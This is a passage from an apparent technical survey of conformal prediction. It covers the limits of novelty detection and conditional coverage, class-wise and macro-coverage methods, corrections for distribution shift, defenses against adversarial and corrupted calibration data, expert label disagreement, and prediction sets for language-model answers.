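*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows how severe that difficulty can be even with the ordinary p-values. With 1,000 calibration examples, no p-value can be below 1/1,001. For 1,000 test inputs and a false discovery rate of 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg must therefore flag at least ten inputs or none. If the batch contains only five outliers, the procedure finds on average 3.1% of them, even when the score separates them perfectly from the ordinary inputs, because it can flag them only when enough ordinary inputs also happen to look extreme. With ten outliers, it finds them all.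 A better score can't help with the batch of five, but doubling the calibration set to 2,000 would lower the smallest possible p-value enough to flag five inputs.

### When novelty leaves no trace in the input

All these methods assume that new kinds of input look different from familiar ones. *CP-POL + PPI* (Ngnie, 2026) proves that no detector can work without some assumption of this kind. Two worlds can have the same distribution of inputs even if every input in the first has a known label, while some inputs in the second, chosen regardless of what they look like, have a new one. A detector that uses only the inputs must behave identically in both worlds. Its false alarm rate in the first and its miss rate in the second therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would catch at most 5% of the inputs with new labels.

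The proof covers the worst case, but real novel inputs often look different from familiar ones. Ngnie gives two conditions under which detection works. If every novel input scores above some level, a cutoff below that level catches them all. Under a weaker condition, high scores are at least λ times as likely for novel inputs as for familiar ones, so the detector flags novel inputs at least λ times as often. Verifying either condition requires more than labelled examples of the old classes.

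New labels can appear even when the data are exchangeable, because there are many labels and some are rare. For example, a face recognition system may process the face of someone who is not in its records. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that the coverage of ordinary prediction sets, which contain only recorded labels, can fall below the target by as much as the probability of a new label.

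They estimate that probability from label counts. Among the n labelled examples and the new one, each is equally likely to be the new one. The new label is therefore unseen about as often as a randomly chosen example has a label that occurs only once. This is the idea behind the Good–Turing estimator, a 1953 method for estimating how likely the next animal is to belong to an undiscovered species. If M₁ labels occur exactly once, the p-value for "this label is new" is

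(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1).

With 999 photographs, including 99 of people who appear only once, the p-value is 100/1,000, or 0.10. Xie and colleagues lower it when the new photograph resembles those of people who appear often. If only nine of the 99 resemble those photographs at least as much as the new one does, the p-value falls to 10/1,000, or 0.01.

The prediction set includes a "joker", a symbol that stands for all unseen labels, unless the p-value is low enough to rule it out. The user splits the allowed error level between wrongly omitting the joker and missing a known label. In tests on 2,000 people from CelebA, coverage stayed close to the 80% target for datasets of 2,000 to 6,000 images, while ordinary prediction sets fell short on the smaller datasets. Those results come from a version that adjusts the split to the data and has no exact guarantee. The version with a fixed split has an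 exact guarantee but gives larger sets.

Ngnie's theorem doesn't contradict this guarantee, because label counts can show how often new people appear without showing who they are. But the guarantee makes the set less informative. Suppose that in the example above, photographs reveal nothing about whether a person is new, and the user allows a 2% risk of wrongly omitting the joker. The p-value is then equally likely to be any multiple of 0.001 up to 0.10, so it rules out the joker only a fifth of the time, and the joker appears in 80% of the sets even though only about 10% of the people are new.

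## What average coverage hides, and the problem of many rare classes

Prediction sets can miss rare labels as well as new ones. Suppose 95% of a hospital's head scans are normal and 5% show a bleed. A program that returns the set "normal" for every scan has 95% coverage and misses every bleed. The conformal guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs and labels.

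Sadinle and colleagues give an example in which the classifier does look at the input. Each input is a number. Class 1 makes up 95% of the data and follows a bell curve centred on −1. Class 2 makes up the other 5% and follows one centred on 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Even with the correct probabilities, the least ambiguous classifier mostly ignores class 2:

| Total coverage | Coverage of class 1 | Coverage of class 2 |
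|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 9% |
| 95% | 99% | 24% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 80% |

Requiring 95% coverage in each class fixes this but increases the average set size from 0.98 labels to 1.31. About 31% of inputs then get both labels. The rare label appears in 39% of the sets and is correct in only about 12% of those.

Coverage can also be uneven when no class is rare. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) ran ordinary conformal prediction on 50,000 ImageNet images with a 90% target. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so coverage was probably lower for water jugs because they are harder to recognise.

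### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

The most ambitious repair is input-conditional coverage, which requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for almost every input x and every possible data distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain its appeal with the example of a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients overall but might hold for none under the age of 25. Patients would want the 95% to apply to them.

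In *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual input, and Vladimir Vovk published a similar result the same year. The theorem applies to inputs with zero probability of repeating exactly, such as continuous measurements. If the input were the answers to three yes-or-no questions, there would be only eight possible inputs, and a user with enough data could calibrate separately for each.

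The proof compares two possible worlds that a user could not distinguish using the data. Suppose the user has 1,000 labelled photographs and a 90% coverage target. Suppose also that a certain photograph belongs to a group of photographs so similar to it that a new photograph has only a one-in-a-million chance of falling into the group. There is then a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 labelled photographs is in the group. The two worlds are identical except that every photograph in the group shows a fox in one and a wolf in the other.

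In the wolf world, the sets for these photographs must contain "wolf" at least 90% of the time. The labelled data are almost always the same in both worlds, so the sets must also contain "wolf" at least 89.9% of the time in the fox world. The same argument works for every other label, and the figure gets closer to 90% as the group gets smaller. With 1,000 labels, the average set must therefore hold about 900, as many as it would with a random score.

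Lei and Wasserman proved the theorem for numerical outcomes, where the prediction interval must be infinitely long. For classification, Sadinle and colleagues state that the set must always contain every label. Strictly, a method could also return every label 90% of the time and no labels the rest of the time, but that is no more useful.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A method with 99.5% overall coverage achieves this. Even if all its misses fell within one such group, they would affect at most 0.5% of the population, or 5% of the group. For numerical outcomes, this crude solution produces much wider intervals than ordinary 95% intervals, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

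Coverage for every group is hard to guarantee because some groups are very contrived. If each input fully determines its label, the inputs whose prediction sets miss the true label form a group with zero coverage. A finite sample without repeated inputs can never rule out that labels are determined this way.

### What remains possible

Coverage is much easier to guarantee for groups that the user chooses in advance. A hospital can divide its patients into age bands and compute a separate cutoff from each band's calibration examples. The rank argument then guarantees coverage in every band. Lei and Wasserman do the same with small regions of the input space. If the distribution changes smoothly from one input to the next, coverage at each input approaches the target as the data grow and the regions shrink.

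Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues give each input the largest cutoff of any sufficiently common group it belongs to. This works well when the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. It works poorly when the groups include every ball, meaning all inputs within some distance of some centre, and the inputs have at least 2n + 1 dimensions, where n is the number of labelled examples. The label sets then have to be as large as if the guarantee covered every conceivable group. With 1,000 examples, this happens from 2,001 dimensions, and Xception describes each image by 2,048 numbers.

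A more flexible option is to choose a function h(x) and require the gap between actual and target coverage, weighted by h, to average zero. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) includes this among the ways around the theorem. If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the requirement gives the target coverage in that group.

### A separate cutoff for every class

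Exact coverage at each input is a poor goal for recognising everyday objects, and Ding and colleagues consider class-conditional coverage more natural for this task. It requires the target coverage within each class. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) explains how to achieve this by calibrating a separate cutoff for each class. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because a class, unlike a single continuous input, can have many examples.

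Calibrating each class separately is difficult because every class needs enough calibration examples for a finite cutoff, at least nine at a 90% target and 19 at a 95% target. If a class has fewer, its label is included in every prediction set.

A class with just enough examples for a finite cutoff still gets an unreliable one. With ten examples and a 90% target, the Beta formula gives a 10.7% chance that the class's long-run coverage is below 80%. About 107 of 1,000 such classes would fall below 80%, even though the guarantee holds for each class on average over calibration sets.

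### Pooling similar classes

Ding and colleagues reduce this problem by sharing data between classes with similar scores. Their method, clustered conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Split the calibration set into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarise the true-label scores of each class by a few percentiles, such as the 50th, 60th, 70th, 80th and 90th.
3. Group classes with similar percentiles, using the standard clustering algorithm k-means.
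4. In the second part, compute one cutoff per cluster from all its examples.

Classes with too few examples for step 2 use a single cutoff computed from the whole second part. Classes that don't look alike, such as flamingos and fire engines, can share a cluster if they are equally easy for the classifier to label.

The method guarantees coverage of 1 − α in each cluster, but not in each class. If no two classes in a cluster have cumulative score distributions that differ by more than ε at any point, every class in the cluster has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. With a 90% target and an ε of 0.05, that is at least 85%. The user cannot verify ε precisely for a class with few examples, and the bound doesn't apply to classes that were too rare to cluster.

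Ding and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, CIFAR-100, the scene collection Places365, and 663 families of living things from iNaturalist, whose nature photographs are spread very unevenly across classes. The table shows the average gap between a class's coverage and the 90% target, in percentage points, when the score is 1 minus the softmax probability. The average set size is in brackets.

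| Dataset and average calibration examples per class | One cutoff | Separate cutoffs | Clustered cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 | 5.2 (1.9) | 7.7 (354.4) | 4.9 (2.5) |
| ImageNet, 20 | 5.2 (1.9) | 5.4 (23.0) | 3.9 (2.7) |
| ImageNet, 75 | 5.2 (1.9) | 2.8 (4.2) | 2.8 (2.7) |
| iNaturalist, 10 | 7.0 (3.1) | 8.7 (469.4) | 6.9 (3.1) |
| iNaturalist, 50 | 7.0 (3.2) | 5.8 (148.7) | 5.7 (3.7) |
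| iNaturalist, 75 | 7.0 (3.2) | 4.8 (55.3) | 5.3 (3.8) |

With an average of ten examples per class, about a third of ImageNet's classes would have fewer than nine by chance. Their labels are included in every set, which explains most of the 354 labels. These classes also make separate cutoffs look worse, because the gap includes coverage above the target as well as below it, even though their labels are never left out. However, Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only classes with coverage at least ten percentage points below the target.

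Clustering helped most with roughly 20 to 75 examples per class. With ten per class, it made little difference on ImageNet and was slightly worse than a single cutoff on CIFAR-100 (a coverage gap of 4.2 points compared with 4.0). On iNaturalist, even with 75 examples per class on average, it reduced the gap by only about a quarter. Using a separate cutoff for each class reduced the gap more but returned sets of 55 labels.

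Changing the score can help as much as changing the cutoffs. On ImageNet, RAPS with a single cutoff had a coverage gap of 3.0 points and sets of about five labels, with only ten examples per class. Clustered cutoffs with the softmax score needed about 50 examples per class to reach a gap of 3.1 points, but their sets averaged only 2.6 labels. Ding and colleagues recommend a single cutoff when most classes have fewer than ten examples, and separate cutoffs when even the rarest class has about 100.

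### Giving every class equal weight

Some collections are so uneven that many classes will never have ten examples. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, proposed a more modest goal for such cases, called macro-coverage. It is the plain average of the class coverages:

macro-coverage = (1/K) × the sum over all K classes of P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y).

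The program that calls every scan normal has a marginal coverage of 95% but a macro-coverage of only 50%. The 2025 paper proposes a score designed for macro-coverage and a way to blend the common cutoff with the class-specific cutoffs, but its methods guarantee only marginal coverage.

In *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) supplied the missing guarantee by weighting the calibration examples. Each class gets a total weight of 1/K, shared equally among its examples. The examples scoring at or below the cutoff must have a combined weight of at least 1 − α plus a correction equal to the largest weight of any single example. The cutoff is the lowest score that meets this condition.

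Suppose a calibration set has 950 normal scans and 50 with bleeds. Each normal scan has a weight of 1/1,900 and each bleed 1/100, so one bleed counts as much as 19 normal scans. The correction is 0.01, so for a 90% target the combined weight must reach 0.91. With many classes, the correction is tiny. For 330 plant species, it is at most 1/330, or about 0.3 percentage points, even if some species have only one example.

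A class with no examples counts as if all its scores were infinite. If such classes hold more than about α of the total weight, the cutoff is infinite and every set contains every label. The user can avoid this by lowering these classes' weights after counting the examples in each class, but the guarantee then constrains their coverage less.

To keep the sets small, the method divides each label's estimated probability by the label's frequency, p(y|x) / p(y). This ranks labels by the macro-coverage they add per unit of ambiguity, just as p(y|x) ranks them by the marginal coverage they add. For example, a species with a probability of 2% that makes up 0.1% of the data scores 20, so it ranks above a species with a probability of 60% that makes up 10% of the data, which scores 6.

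Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this on 330 plant species from Pl@ntNet, a plant identification app, and 857 species from iNaturalist. The most common species was 100 times as common as the rarest in the first collection and ten times in the second. These are the average set sizes:

| Cutoff and score | Pl@ntNet, 95% target | iNaturalist, 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, softmax | 5.9 | 10.1 |
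| One cutoff, adjusted score | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Separate cutoffs | 263.4 | 206.4 |
| Label weights, softmax | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Label weights, adjusted score | 4.4 | 7.5 |

Label weights with the adjusted score reached the macro-coverage target with far fewer labels than separate cutoffs. Macro-coverage had little room to improve on iNaturalist, where it was already 89.4% with a single cutoff and the softmax score. The gain was clearer on Pl@ntNet when the team gave the 33 rarest species ten times the weight of the others. With a 90% target, weighted average coverage was 65.6% with a single cutoff and the softmax score, and 90.1% with label weights.

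In the table, both scores had a marginal coverage of about 95% with a single cutoff on Pl@ntNet, but the adjusted score gave smaller sets. This is surprising because the softmax score would give the smallest possible sets if the network's probabilities were correct. The probabilities must therefore be inaccurate, perhaps because the network gives rare species too little probability.

The tests left out species with too few images to measure their coverage, so they don't show how well the method covers the rarest ones. Macro-coverage is still an average, so with 330 species, it can be 90% even if 33 of them have no coverage, provided the rest have 100%.

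### Sets made of broader categories

A long list of species may be less helpful than the answer "some kind of orchid". *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2025) uses a hierarchy of labels to build prediction sets from such broader categories. For ImageNet, the hierarchy is a tree with 1,816 nodes, of which 1,000 are the original labels and the rest are categories such as "dog" and "artifact".

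The user decides how many nodes a set may contain. For each input, an optimisation program finds the combination of nodes that covers the fewest labels while keeping their total estimated probability at or above τ. A higher τ usually gives broader sets, but the best combination can switch to a different branch of the tree and exclude the true label. Coverage therefore doesn't always rise with τ, and the usual way of finding a cutoff doesn't work. The method starts with a high τ, lowers it in steps, and stops before the sets miss the true label too often on the calibration data.

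Zhang and colleagues offer two guarantees, ordinary average coverage and a stricter one under which coverage is at least 1 − α for, say, 99% of calibration sets. The stricter guarantee holds because the search can end at a bad τ only if the first bad value passes its test, and the limit on misses keeps the probability of that below 1%.

For a picture of a balance beam, the ordinary conformal set at a 95% coverage target was "balance beam", "horizontal bar" and "parallel bars". The structured set was the single category "gymnastic apparatus", which is easier for someone who doesn't know the sport to understand.

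Simpler sets, made of fewer intervals, can contain many more labels. In a test on 262 questions about years between 1970 and 2020, the language model Llama 3.1 70B answered only about a third correctly. One question asked for the year a building was completed, which was 1979. The ordinary set contained six separate years. At a 90% target, the structured set was 1979–2019 (41 years) when limited to one interval, and 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015–2019 (eight years) when allowed four. Average coverage in the test stayed close to or above every target from 80% to 95%.

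The hierarchy can help a rare class that shares a category with a common one, since "dog" includes every breed. But neither guarantee applies to individual classes, so a rare label on a separate branch can still be missing every time.

### What each compromise gives up

The guarantees differ most in how badly they allow a single rare class to fare. The table assumes a 90% target.

| Method | What has at least 90% coverage | Lowest coverage allowed for one rare class | Main cost |
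|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | All cases on average | 0%, if the class makes up 10% of cases or less | Neglected classes |
| Separate cutoffs | Every class | 90% | Huge sets when examples are scarce |
| Clustered cutoffs | Every cluster | 90% minus ε, or 0% if ε is large | Slightly larger sets, some data spent on clustering |
| Label weights | The average of all classes | 0%, if there are ten classes or more | Somewhat larger sets |
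| Label hierarchy | All cases on average | 0%, if the class makes up 10% of cases or less | Less specific answers |

For a plant app with thousands of species, label weights seem the best compromise, because no single miss is disastrous and users can check four or five suggestions. They are a poor choice for the hospital if the scans have dozens of possible diagnoses, because high coverage of harmless conditions could offset low coverage of bleeds.

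However, separate calibration works for any grouping of labels fixed in advance, so the hospital can give bleeds their own cutoff and pool the other diagnoses. With 100 calibration scans of bleeds, long-run coverage for bleeds would average about 90%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points, no matter how rare the other conditions are.

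## When new inputs or calibration labels break the assumptions

Suppose a tenth of a hospital's scans are hard to read, and its prediction sets contain the true label for 94% of easy scans and 54% of hard ones. Average coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54%, or 90%. If the hospital starts accepting referrals and half of its scans become hard, coverage falls to 74%, even though the model and the cutoff have not changed. The rank argument no longer applies because the new scans are not exchangeable with the calibration scans.

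### Weighting the calibration examples

In this example the mix of inputs changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift: p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for it by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The weight of an example with input x is the likelihood ratio

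w(x) = (density of x among new inputs) / (density of x among calibration inputs).

Hard scans rise from 10% to 50% of the total, so each has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each easy scan has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so one hard scan counts as much as nine easy ones.

For a new input x, calibration example i gets the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The new input gets the remaining share, and the method treats its score as infinite. The cutoff is the lowest score for which the examples with that score or lower have a combined share of at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal cutoff.

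The proof again uses the unordered bag of n + 1 examples. Under exchangeability, each example is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to the example's weight, so a given hard scan is nine times as likely to be the new one as a given easy scan. The weighted cutoff accounts for these unequal probabilities, so average coverage on the new inputs is again at least 1 − α, though coverage can still be lower for hard scans than for easy ones.

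Weighting makes the cutoff less reliable, because a few examples now do most of the work. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 900 easy and 100 hard calibration scans, this gives 360 instead of 1,000. If a new input's weight is more than a ninth of the calibration examples' combined weight, a 90% target makes the cutoff infinite, so the set contains every label.

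Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, where the prediction was an interval for the sound level. The target was 90%, and they averaged coverage over 5,000 random splits of the data:

| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary cutoff | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary cutoff | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
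| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

They estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish the calibration inputs from the new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability q of being new, the input's weight is q/(1 − q). This method requires new inputs but not their labels, and the weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor.

The test was favourable because there were only five input variables and the researchers had created the shift with a formula that logistic regression, one of their two classifiers, could fit exactly. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which implied an infinite weight, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. The method can't correct for kinds of input that never occur in the calibration data, or for changes in p(y|x) itself, such as when doctors adopt a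 new definition of a disease.

A different correction applies to label shift, where classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. During a flu outbreak, for example, more patients have flu, but their symptoms don't change. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with extending the weighted method to this case in 2021. Separate cutoffs for each class need no correction, because coverage within a class doesn't depend on how common the class is.

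### Language models and new subjects

Prompts to language models vary too much for anyone to estimate the densities directly. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, using a model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They then train a classifier on these numbers to distinguish the calibration prompts from a batch of unlabelled prompts on the new subject.

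Even with this simplification, a new prompt can have such a large weight that the set contains every answer. Lin and colleagues therefore replace its weight with the largest weight of any calibration example, so all new prompts share one cutoff. With a 90% target, their bounds imply that the cutoff is finite if the effective sample size is at least 81 and infinite if it is below 9.

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. Coverage can fall below the target by an amount that depends on how much the distribution of scores differs between the two subjects, and the user can't measure this shortfall without labels from the new subject.

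The researchers tested 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on questions from the MMLU benchmark with six answer options. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With the ordinary cutoff and a 90% target, every model's coverage was well below 90% on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half of them. The weighted method raised every model's median coverage and left fewer pairs below the target, while the sets grew only modestly. Coverage changed little for pairs that already met the target.

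These results are encouraging, but Lin and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary conformal prediction. A user could increase coverage by raising the target from 90% to 93%, and the experiment doesn't show how much better the weights work than this change. The models are also several generations old.

Correcting for a large shift can make the label sets much larger. *ImageNet-R* contains paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), a method designed for unlabelled new data reached its coverage target on these images only with very large sets.

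### Updating the error level as labels arrive

If the true label becomes known soon after each prediction, the user doesn't need to know how the data are changing. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the error level after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the error level by 0.009, which tends to make the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one prediction in ten is a miss.

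The error level cannot drift far. If it reaches zero or less, the method returns every label, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If it reaches 1 or more, the method returns no labels, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how many more misses there can be than the user accepted. If the level starts at 0.1, the share of misses after T predictions differs from 10% by at most

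(0.9 + γ) / (γT).

With γ = 0.01, this is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 points after 10,000.

The bound holds for any data, even if an opponent chose every input. But it applies only to the average over a long period, so coverage can stay low for a while after a sudden change. When the hospital's share of misses jumps from 10% to 26%, the error level at first falls by only about 0.0016 per scan, so it takes at least 30 scans on average to go from 0.10 to 0.05. A larger γ speeds this up but makes the set sizes fluctuate more. The method is of little use if the hospital waits months for each diagnosis.

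### Attacks on new inputs

An attacker can do much more damage than an ordinary shift. Suppose the cutoff is 0.82 and the label "fox" scores 0.45 for a photograph of a fox. The attacker works out whether slightly lightening or darkening each pixel would raise that score, and changes the pixel accordingly. Thousands of these tiny changes together can push the score above 0.82, which removes "fox" from the set.

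*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks on standard image classifiers cut coverage to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet, with a 90% target and the score 1 − p. The size of an attack, defined as the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values, was limited to 0.125 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack of size 0.125 spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each of its 3,072 values by about 0.002. Gendler and colleagues note that the density-based score of Hechtlinger and colleagues tends to withstand attacks better in experiments, but it has no coverage guarantee under attack.

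If the user knows that no permitted attack can raise a score by more than M, they can raise the cutoff by M. This keeps every true label that would have been in the set before the attack, so coverage is still at least 1 − α. However, M is hard to find because a neural network's output can change abruptly.

Gendler and colleagues solved this with randomized smoothing. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and average the label's score over the copies. An attack of size δ changes the noisy copies' distribution only slightly, so it can't change the average much. They then convert the average to a position on the standard bell curve, where M is at most δ/σ. With δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the cutoff rises by half a standard deviation, for example from 0.80 to 0.91 on the average score. A label then needs an average probability of only 0.09 to enter the set,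 instead of 0.20.

Smoothing alone restored coverage to between 87% and 88% on the three datasets, and adding the higher cutoff raised it to slightly above 90%. The original guarantee assumed an exact average, but the experiments estimated it from 64 to 256 noisy copies of each image. Later methods accounted for the sampling error, but the first of them needed about 10,000 copies per image to keep the sets acceptably small.

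Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy. They add noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image. This keeps the images exchangeable, so ordinary calibration works on the noisy versions. They then bound how much an attack can reduce the probability that the noisy image's set contains the true label. If average coverage without an attack is at least β, then under any attack of size r it is at least

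Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, coverage of 90% could fall to 78%. To guarantee 90% under attack, the user therefore calibrates for 96.3%.

The table shows how much larger the prediction sets must be to guarantee 90% coverage under attack. The classifiers are ResNets trained on noisy images, with σ = 0.5, and the calibration targets come from the formula.

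| Largest attack | Calibration target | Average set, CIFAR-10 | Average set, ImageNet | ImageNet sets with five labels or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 2.7 | 14.0 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.7 | 34.0 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 5.3 | 98.5 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 10 | 275.2 | 6% |

Even in the first row, the ImageNet sets are several times as large as the sets of about two labels that good classifiers produce without protection. The 91.9% calibration target explains little of that difference, which probably comes mostly from having to classify very noisy images. In the last row, every CIFAR-10 set contains all ten labels because the calibration set had only about 205 images, and a finite cutoff at 99.7% requires roughly 370.

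The method's main advantage is speed. Zargarbashi and colleagues processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes, using a larger model that removes the noise from each image before classifying it. An earlier method with similar set sizes needed 128 noisy copies of each image and would have taken almost six hours.

The sets vary more from one random draw to the next. The noise must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows it in advance can break the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks larger than the chosen limit r. This protection may be practical for ten classes, but for 1,000 the sets are too long for most uses unless the attacks are very small.

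### Corrupted calibration data

The calibration set can also contain errors, or an attacker may have tampered with it. A counting argument limits the damage. Suppose k of the n calibration scores are wrong. They can lower the cutoff by at most k places in the original order. By the rank argument,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − k/(n+1).

Lin and colleagues' general bound gives the same figure when all the weights are equal. With 1,000 calibration examples, 50 of them corrupted, and a 90% target, coverage is at least 85%. A user who suspects that up to 50 examples are corrupted can set the target to 95% and still be sure of at least 90% coverage. If 100 of the 1,000 might be corrupted, no finite cutoff can guarantee 90%.

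The worst case occurs when the corrupted examples have very low scores. An attacker could cause this by replacing true labels with the labels the model scores as most likely. It can also happen by accident if annotators accept the model's predicted labels without checking them.

Careless labelling often has the opposite effect. A label chosen at random usually fits the input badly, so it gets a high score, which raises the cutoff. If all 50 bad examples score above the cutoff, coverage of the true labels rises to about 94.7%, and the sets are larger than necessary.

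The counting bound holds however the corrupted examples were changed. If an attacker can make only small changes to the inputs, bounds on the scores can give a better guarantee, even if the attacker alters every calibration example. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a 2024 method that uses these bounds to protect against changes to both calibration examples and new inputs.

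### When experts disagree about the label

All these guarantees assume that each calibration example has one true label. But experts may disagree, and datasets usually record only the majority vote. Conformal prediction then guarantees coverage of that vote. Suppose that for every image in a group, six out of ten experts choose label A and four choose B. A method that returns only A covers the majority vote every time, but covers a randomly chosen expert's label only 60% of the time.

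Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which Stutz and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the experts' disagreement in the calibration data. For each calibration image, it draws a label at random in proportion to the experts' votes, so the images above would get A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. It repeats this to produce many versions of the calibration set, computes a p-value for each candidate label in every version, and averages each label's p-values across the versions.

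The versions contain the same images, so their p-values are not independent, and averaging them guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α. Using the largest p-value instead restores the guarantee of 1 − α. The resulting prediction set contains every label that appears in the ordinary prediction set from any version, so it is at least as large as each of those sets.

Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, tried this on 1,256 images of galaxies that emit jets of radio waves. Astronomers sort these galaxies into two main types, FRI (brightest near the centre) and FRII (brightest towards the ends), plus rare hybrids. Eight astronomers added their own labels to the original ones, bringing the average to 4.7 per image. The researchers set aside an eighth of the images for calibration and drew 100 labels for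 each of those images.

The sets were very sensitive to the coverage target. At 84%, almost all contained one label, but at 85% many contained two or three, and some jumped from one label to three. The researchers chose 87%. Because they had so few images, they expected measured coverage to fall anywhere between 80% and 94%.

Set size correlated only weakly (0.30) with the astronomers' disagreement. One reason may be that several astronomers chose FRII whenever an image was too blurred to classify. Their votes then agreed even though they were unsure, so the calibration data showed less ambiguity than there was. Walls and colleagues warn that this may have made the cutoff too low and the sets too small.

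Astronomers can't check their labels against these galaxies' actual types, because nobody can get a better view of them. Sampling from the votes therefore guarantees coverage of the labels astronomers would give, which reflect their shared habits, but not of the actual types. Walls and colleagues suggest collecting more votes per image and asking annotators how confident they are, so that a guess counts for less. In medicine, a later biopsy can sometimes reveal the true diagnosis and show where the experts' labels were wrong.

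## Sets of answers from generative models

On a multiple-choice question, a language model works as an ordinary classifier whose labels are the answer options. It computes a logit for every possible next word or symbol, so a user can take the logits for "A", "B", "C" and "D", apply the softmax to them, and calibrate as usual.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tried this on 16 subjects from the MMLU benchmark with LLaMA-13B, an open model released that year. They put each question to the model ten times, with a different solved example in the prompt each time, and averaged the probabilities. They calibrated each subject separately, using half of its questions and the score 1 − p. Average coverage reached the target in every subject, though it fell to about 83% for a 90% target when they calibrated on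 high-school computer science and tested on business ethics. These are the average set sizes in four subjects:

| Subject | 90% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The model's top answer was right more often when the set was small, so a user could send questions with large sets to a person. But sets built from random scores would contain, on average, about 3.6 of the four options at a 90% target and 3.2 at an 80% target, so the sets for formal logic were no smaller than random ones. Newer models do better. In the MMLU tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B produced smaller sets than LLaMA-13B in most subjects, even at a stricter target, although the mix of subjects may have differed.

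*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) asks the model the question again with only the options in the set. If the set contains C and D, the model chooses between those two. Having fewer wrong options may help, but accuracy in the second round can't exceed the coverage of the sets, because the model can't choose the right option when the set leaves it out.

### When the answers are free text

A free-text question has no list of options. Even answers of 20 words or fewer are too many to score one by one, so the user can only sample answers from the model and build a set from those.

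Several answers may also be correct. Two programs can sort a list in different ways, and two summaries can report the same news in different words. Methods for free text therefore aim for a set with at least one acceptable answer. An admission function assigns 1 to each acceptable answer and 0 to the rest. For code, it can run the program on test cases, and for trivia, it can compare the answer with a reference. For a medical report, a doctor or another model has to evaluate the answer.

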